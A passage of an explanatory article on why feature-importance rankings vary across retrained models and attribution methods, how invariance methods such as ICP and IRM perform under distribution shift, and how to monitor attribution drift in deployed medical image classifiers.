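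Researchers often average scores over many models to get a steadier ranking. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers doing this. Each averaged 100 models, covering ten penalty strengths on ten divisions of the data, and reported the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of these genes were also in the top 50 of the closest single model. The closest model depended largely on the range of penalties the researcher had tried. In a larger simulation of 350 researchers, the centre of that range and the penalty of the closest model had a rank correlation of 0.92. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the original 50 reports because most of the averaged models had weak penalties.

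For 43 of the 50 researchers, the averaged list also contained more of the genes typical of both strong and weak penalties than any one of their 100 models. So the list was close to a real model's ranking, but its combination of genes came partly from the averaging.

In another case, the averaged ranking did not closely match any single model's ranking. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting radiation resistance from the activity of 22,835 genes in 915 tumours, and trained 20 models on different resamples of the patients. Of the 50 genes with the highest average importance, the closest model had only 23 in its top 50, and no gene was in all 20 models' lists. The models may not have been equally good, since their AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, although some of that range may be due to testing each model on different patients.

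The same data can also produce stable rankings. When Bensmail trained ensembles of decision trees on the tumour data with different random seeds, their importance scores were nearly identical. Correlated genes may explain why the logistic regressions differed. Compressing the genes into uncorrelated combinations removed the separate groups of explanations, but it also discarded much of the data, so the cause remains uncertain.

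### Scores that change while the model stays the same

Even without retraining, a tiny change in the input can reverse the ranking of importance scores. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two features, the gradient assigns all the importance to the first feature for the input (1.01, 1) and to the second for (1, 1.01). The gradient is correct in both cases, and the output is 1.01 each time.

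Neural networks contain many such switching points. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) exploited them to change heatmaps on purpose. They searched for changes to a photograph that people would hardly notice and that left the predicted label the same, but moved as many pixels as possible out of the top k. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. All three methods could produce very different heatmaps for nearly identical pictures.

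The attack finds the most damaging change, so it doesn't show how much heatmaps vary with ordinary camera noise. But someone could use it to hide a model's reliance on a tag by making the heatmap highlight something else, which is another reason to test for that reliance by editing the tag.

Scores also change with the attribution method. Krishna and colleagues documented this disagreement in 2022, and some of it is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. When Bensmail grouped the logistic regressions by their LIME scores, every division of the data produced two groups, while SHAP scores produced between two and six. Both methods showed that the scores changed gradually with the penalty, so that finding is more reliable than any count of groups.

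Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, so they add another source of variation. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different units. A unit for "hospital tag" may therefore appear with one seed but not another, even though the model under test has not changed. An auditor who finds a suspicious unit could train a second autoencoder on the same activations with a new seed and repeat the procedure. The two lists of units may differ, so the important comparison is whether switching off the suspicious units has the same effect on predictions.

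### Telling a changed model from a noisy explainer

Two importance rankings can differ because the models differ or because the method gives different scores for the same model. The first check is to run the method twice on one model and one input. LIME can give different results each time because it uses randomly altered copies of the input, while a plain gradient should stay the same. The next check is to change the examples and the model one at a time, starting with the examples.

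Bensmail did this for the 20 models of radiation resistance. In the comparison with 40 patients at a time, the overlaps between top-50 lists were as follows:

| What differed | Jaccard index | Approximate number of shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 0.887 | 47 |
| Model only | 0.108 | 10 |
| Both | 0.099 | 9 |

Changing the patients hardly altered the list, but changing the model replaced most of it. Noise from using only 40 patients can't explain the difference, because it would have lowered the first figure too. All three comparisons need to use the same number of patients, since scores averaged over fewer patients are noisier.

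Models can have very different importance scores and still behave the same way. Bensmail also trained neural networks on the tumour data with different seeds, and in some splits of the data, a few networks had SHAP scores that were almost the opposite of the rest. These networks compute one raw score for "tumour" and another for "normal", and the prediction depends only on the difference. SHAP was applied to just one of the two. Suppose one network's raw scores are x for "tumour" and 0 for "normal", and another's are −x and −2x. The difference is x in both, so they always make the same prediction, but raising x increases the raw "tumour" score in the first network and lowers it in the second. LIME was applied to the predicted probability instead, and its scores showed no such reversal.

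The final check is to edit the feature in the input and run both models on the result. If adding a hospital tag raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by 15 percentage points in one model but doesn't change it in the other, the models rely on the tag differently, whatever their attribution scores are. If both models respond alike to this and similar edits, the difference in their scores probably comes from the attribution method.

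### What to report instead of one ranking

A single ranking doesn't show this variation, so several researchers recommend reporting the results from many models. Apicella and colleagues advise giving the standard deviation of each averaged score, or how often each feature appears in the top k. They also recommend recording the random seeds for initial weights, example order and dropout separately, and treating an input as uncertain when good models disagree on it.

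When features are closely correlated, it helps to report results for the group as well as for each member. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally accurate models and lists the top three features in each. The hospital tag appears in all 20 lists. Each list also contains exactly one of two correlated signs of lung illness, the first in 11 lists and the second in 9. Each sign looks unreliable on its own, but the pair is as consistent as the tag. The developer can report that the tag and one of the lung signs are among the top three features in every model, and that the choice of sign is arbitrary.

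Keeping only the features that recur in most models is stricter, but it also loses information. Bensmail's simulated researchers obtained a list of about 24 genes when they kept those in the top 50 of at least 70% of their models. At least one real model contained the whole list, but the list included none of the 11 genes that consistently appeared only with the strongest penalties. A filter like this would also hide a spurious cue used by only a third of the models, which a developer choosing among them would most want to know about.

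Bensmail therefore recommends publishing the range of settings behind an average and the share of the reported features that the closest-matching single model contains. That share was 82% for the tumour models and 46% for the models of radiation resistance. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes explaining a small set of good models chosen for their different attributions, which would show a strategy that only a minority of models use.

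For a suspected shortcut, the most useful addition is to test every retrained model with the same edit to the images. A developer might report that adding the tag changed the diagnosis in 2% to 40% of images, depending on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests like this for any behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee. If the tag changes many diagnoses in every model, the developer should look for different data. If the effect varies widely between models, the developer can select the ones that respond least and confirm the choice on new images.

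## What the tests say about reliability after deployment

Editing images can show that a hospital tag changes 40% of a model's diagnoses, but not whether the tag will have the same relationship to disease next year or at another hospital. Finding that out requires data from several settings, which statisticians call *environments*, such as different hospitals, states, camera types or years.

A set of features S is *invariant* if the distribution of the correct answer, given those features, is the same in every environment:

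Pᵉ(Y | X_S) = Pᶠ(Y | X_S) for all environments e and f

Here Y is the correct answer and X_S stands for the values of the features in S. This definition can exclude a feature even when the illness looks the same everywhere. Suppose that a shadow appears on the lungs of 85% of ill patients and 15% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half of the patients are ill, 85% of those with the shadow are ill, but at one where a tenth are ill, only 39% are. The shadow isn't invariant in this sense, because what it implies depends on how common the illness is. A model can still use the shadow at both hospitals if someone adjusts its probabilities to the local rate of illness.

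### Testing sets of features for invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the definition into a statistical test. They start from the idea that the direct causes of an answer should predict it in the same way wherever the rest of the world changes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has a fast version with four steps:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
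2. For each set, fit one regression to the data from all environments together, and compute the residuals (the real answers minus the predicted ones).
3. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the set if they don't.
4. Report only the features that belong to every surviving set.

Two invented hospitals have 1,000 patients each. Hospital A has 500 smokers and hospital B has 200. At both, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers are ill. Staff at A put a tag on the X-rays of 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, while staff at B tag half of each group. Because the answer is yes or no, we can compare the rates of illness directly.

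| Features in the set | Patients | Ill at A | Ill at B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 20% | 14% | Rejected |
| Smoking | Smokers | 30% | 30% | Survives |
| | Non-smokers | 10% | 10% | |
| Tag | Tagged | 50% | 14% | Rejected |
| | Untagged | 6% | 14% | |
| Smoking and tag | Tagged smokers | 63% | 30% | Rejected |

Only the set containing smoking alone survives, so the method reports smoking. If B had 500 smokers too, 20% of the patients would be ill at both hospitals, so the empty set would also survive. The two surviving sets would have no feature in common, and the method would report nothing. With only one environment, the empty set always survives, so the method never identifies a cause.

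The method limits false discoveries. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, it keeps the set of true causes at least 95% of the time. When it does, the final list contains only true causes, because it includes only features shared by every set the test keeps. This assumes that the environments don't affect the answer directly, as they would if the two hospitals diagnosed the illness by different standards. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the features and the answer.

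The method can miss any number of causes, and the features it reports may not make a reliable model. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) points out that the reported set may not be invariant itself. For example, if smoking with age and smoking with income both pass the test, the method reports only smoking, which may fail on its own. The number of sets to test also doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, and testing every set of pixels in an X-ray is infeasible.

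### Training a network to be invariant

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids listing sets. It looks for an internal representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. The usual approximation, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, φ is the model's output score and w is a number that multiplies it. If a model uses the tag, hospital A's error would fall if the model trusted the tag more, and hospital B's would fall if it trusted the tag less. The slopes are then not zero, and the model pays a penalty. As *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains, setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on the pooled data, and a larger λ enforces the condition more strictly.

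*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM, ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They tried three ways of choosing each method's settings and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the unseen environment.

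| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training environment at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Labelled images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method improved on the average of ordinary training by more than one point, however the researchers chose its settings. The coloured digits are the most instructive case because the relation between colour and label changes from one environment to another. IRM did much better than ordinary training on them, but only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled images from the test environment. Models that use colour score well on held-out images from the training environments, so a developer who relies on those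 scores is led to choose the wrong settings. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ordinary training even when the researchers used test-environment images to choose its settings.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two general reasons why ordinary training often does better than training for invariance. The available environments usually don't differ enough to reveal which features are invariant. Even when they do, the invariant features may predict the answer poorly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also found that IRMv1, the practical approximation of invariant risk minimization, does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to the spurious features it is meant to remove.

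Newer comparisons mostly give similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the paper's two settings. On the GRACE heart registry, Gourabathina and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for IRM, 3.4 points below ordinary training, although they tested on subgroups of the same registry instead of new hospitals.

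Special training methods can beat ordinary training when a cue is very strong and then reverses. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training stays biased when there are hidden common causes or features that the answer itself affects, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) can find the right model. Consistent with this result, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that special methods significantly beat ordinary training only when the planted correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the cue.

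### Predictors restricted to causes

If causal relations are stable, a model that uses only causes of the answer should generalize better to new environments than one that uses all available features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Each task covered several environments, such as states or racial groups.

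The researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research. For predicting diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader "arguably causal" group added features such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them. The researchers then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them both in the environment they were trained in and in a new one.

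In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the original and new environments, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new environment than that of the causal models. The causal models had a smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave the most common answer for every patient. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of the six tasks on which it was tested.

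For predicting deaths in hospital, the narrow selection kept only 5 of 7,491 features, and a model with so little information would probably do worse than the full model whichever five it had. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority answer. The arguably causal selection is a fairer test because it kept 1,445 features for the hospital task. It narrowed the gap, but its models still did not beat the full models. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. The only subsets that significantly beat the full set were a few in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of a correct answer.

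Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, which guarantees the smallest error under the worst possible change to the features, but real environments may differ much less than that. They also point out that causal relations can vary from place to place. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. If two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one may also be the best for the other, and it should use every feature that helps.

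In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by examining which features' relations to the answer had changed. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, several features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relations changed most, while many non-causal features barely changed. Either the labels were wrong or hidden variables disturbed the relations, so the full models performed better partly because they had more stable features to use.

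*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures under distribution shift to hidden variables. In one simulation, the target rises with a feature in every environment, but a hidden variable shifts the environments so far apart that a model trained on the pooled data learns that the target falls. IRM also learned the wrong direction. Giving the model summary statistics of each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable helped further. A feature can therefore be useful without being a cause, because it provides information about a variable that wasn't measured.

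*When Shifts Happen* by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, a later version of the work, reports that boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A standard neural network was slightly more accurate with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). Most of the benefit thus came from including the arguably causal features, and the remaining features added little.

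Another objection concerns the test environments. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training looks so good because many benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* says that an average over the test data can hide groups of examples for which higher accuracy on data like the training data goes with lower accuracy on the group. The paper used software to search for these groups, so finding them doesn't show how often a user would encounter one. Nastl and Hardt's result still holds for the changes they studied, but it offers little reassurance where the correlation with a hospital tag might reverse.

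### When a non-causal cue is worth keeping

The synthetic experiment of Machlanski and colleagues makes the choice easy to calculate. Simplify it to

y = x + s·r + noise

where x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. During training s is 1. A model with both features predicts x + r, and a model restricted to x predicts x. Their average squared errors are (1 − s)² + 1 and s² + 1.

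| Relation of r to the answer | Model with both features | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

The extra feature helps as long as it keeps more than half of its original effect. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but r can contribute to y in the equation, so the calculation concerns whether a relation lasts, not whether it is causal.

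Which rule is better also depends on how likely the correlation is to reverse. In the invented set of X-rays, the tag rule is 5 percentage points more accurate than the lung rule while the correlation holds and 75 points less accurate if it reverses. The lung rule is therefore more accurate on average if the chance of reversal is above one in 16. In medicine, a sudden failure may also do more harm than the same number of errors spread evenly over time.

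Non-causal features such as symptoms can be worth keeping. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, a model restricted to causes of the disease can't use any symptom, even one that indicates cancer equally well in all groups of patients. Other symptoms may look different on different skin tones. If developers don't know whether a symptom will be reliable at a new hospital, they can train one model with it and one without, then compare the two on a few labelled cases from that hospital.

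The number of cases needed depends on how different the two models' errors are. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that no procedure can reliably pick the better model with fewer than about 1/Δ cases, where Δ is the difference between the models' average errors. They also give a procedure that needs only about 1/Δ cases if there is enough training data. Ordinary cross-validation may need about 1/Δ², so halving the difference quadruples the number of cases. Detecting a small change in a cue therefore takes more cases than detecting a large one, but a small change also matters less.

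A developer can also give the model information about the environment each input comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that this can help when the same input implies different answers in different environments. On a benchmark of photographs, drawings and paintings, it raised the accuracy of a classifier built on a small network from 87.6% to 89.0%, but made no difference with one of the large networks. A model given the hospital's identity could learn to use the tag at A and ignore it at B, but it would need local data at a third hospital.

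The argument for using causal features is stronger when people intervene on the features. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes models that predicted lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. In another observational study, the model with all three features predicted slightly better than one with only smoking and diet. In a randomised trial, the smaller model predicted better, because including lung volume had distorted the estimated effect of smoking. A hospital that uses predictions to choose treatments intervenes in this way, and may change the relationships the model learned.

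### From other places to later years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing places. Reddy and colleagues note that ecologists similarly study different locations to infer how one location will change, a method called space-for-time substitution. For a deployed model, this works only if next year's changes resemble today's differences between hospitals. A new scanner may meet that condition if another hospital already has it, but a new disease may not.

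One direct test over time is to train a model on data up to some date and test it on later years. A drop in accuracy alone is ambiguous, because the later cases may be harder. For example, a model trained on records up to 2020 might be right on 88% of held-out records from 2020 and 80% of records from 2024. If a model trained on recent data also gets 80% on the 2024 records, those cases are probably harder. If the newer model gets 88%, the old one relies on relations that have changed. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may prove useful for predicting deaths in hospital across a change of the clinical information system, since the change alters how staff record things and not why patients die.

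The groups that need testing also change. Gourabathina and colleagues point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination, earlier infections and new treatments each in turn changed which groups of patients mattered. A model tuned for the groups of early 2020 could fail on groups that formed later.

Epic's sepsis model, which many US hospitals used to warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, is a well-known example of a model that failed after deployment. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) write that the model looked promising on historical data, but independent evaluations found that it missed many cases and raised too many false alarms. They attribute this largely to its training data, which relied on billing codes that hospitals had assigned afterwards instead of signs available when sepsis began. The live records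 were also more fragmented and noisy than the curated ones. The failure looks more like a training artifact that was present from the start than a gradual decline. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate lessons, so we can't use their review to estimate how often deployed models fail.

The same review warns of slower change in radiotherapy. Models that plan treatments often learn the preferences of the hospital that supplied the data, and may become outdated as equipment and methods change. A test that compares the model's plans with that hospital's old plans would not reveal the problem.

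### Monitoring importance scores

Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis only weeks after a prediction, so a drop in accuracy can take weeks to appear. Importance scores don't need the diagnosis. To monitor *attribution drift*, a developer records the distribution of each feature's scores at launch and compares it with the distribution in use. One simple measure sorts the scores into ranges and computes

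drift = ½ Σ_b |p_b − q_b|

where p_b is the share of scores in range b at launch and q_b is the share now. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose the tag gets a high attribution score on tagged images and a low one on the rest, and half the images carry a tag at launch. New software then tags 80% of them. The share of high scores rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of low scores falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the drift is 0.3. The developer can compare this with the drift between ordinary weeks to decide whether it is unusual. The attribution method and its baseline have to stay the same, or the scores may change for reasons unrelated to the patients.

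An alarm is a reason to investigate because it doesn't identify the cause of the change. The next steps are to find out which images account for the change, ask the hospital what it has altered, edit the tag on recent images to measure the tag's effect, and have doctors label a sample. Many alarms will be harmless. For example, a winter wave of pneumonia changes the scores for shadows on the lungs even if the model handles every case correctly.

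Monitoring attribution drift gives more weight to features that affect the output than monitoring the inputs does. If a new scanner changes image brightness and the model ignores brightness, the attribution scores should stay about the same, provided that the attribution method doesn't highlight features the model ignores.

A more basic limit is that the monitor can't detect when the correct answers for the same inputs have changed. If the model and the method stay fixed, the scores depend only on the inputs, so their distribution can change only if the inputs change.

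In the hospital tag example, measured drift can stay at zero while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Suppose the hospital starts to use the tag for routine check-ups, so that 50 ill and 450 healthy patients carry it instead of 450 ill and 50 healthy. There are still 500 tagged images, so the tag rule gives the same mix of diagnoses and the tag's attributions have the same distribution. Permutation importance based on accuracy would reveal the reversal, because shuffling the tags would now raise accuracy to about 50%. But it requires the correct diagnoses, and anyone who has them could simply count the errors.

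Comparing a model's current behavior with its behavior at launch doesn't help if the model was already faulty then. If the developers of a sepsis model had taken their baseline from its first weeks in hospitals, later weeks might have looked normal. A baseline from the held-out development data gives them a chance to notice that live records produce different scores from the curated ones.

Attribution drift can give earlier warning than accuracy when a failure begins with a change in the inputs and the correct answers arrive late. If diagnoses take six weeks and the tagging software changes on Monday, the importance scores may shift within days. Counting the tags or tracking how often the model predicts illness has the same advantage, since neither depends on the diagnoses. To show that importance scores add something, researchers would have to replay real failures with all of these monitors,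 set each to raise the same number of false alarms, and record which one raises an alarm first.

### What to test again

Retraining can change which cues a model uses, so an earlier test result may not apply to the new version. The tests developers need depend on what changed.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, retrained on the same data | Edits of every known cue; accuracy for each group; a new baseline for importance scores |
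| The model, retrained on new data | All of the above; a fresh search for unknown cues; accuracy on the latest period and on a site left out of training |
| The hospital's equipment or procedures | Attribution drift; edits on recent images; accuracy on a newly labelled sample |
| The hospital where the model is used | The correlation between each known cue and the diagnosis; accuracy for each local group |

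Image edits are the best tests to start with, because they take little work and a developer can run the old and new models on the same pairs of images. Tests inside the network take more work, because a concept vector or sparse autoencoder describes the old model's activations and someone has to refit it before using it on the new model.

Developers who add new data need to choose the test set carefully, because a cue that appeared in the latest year will also help the model on test images from that year. They can keep a fixed test set from earlier years to check whether the model has become worse at something it used to do well. They can also keep one hospital out of training, which gives them a chance to catch cues that the other hospitals share. If they use that hospital's results to choose between models every few months, it gradually stops being an independent test, and they need another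 one.
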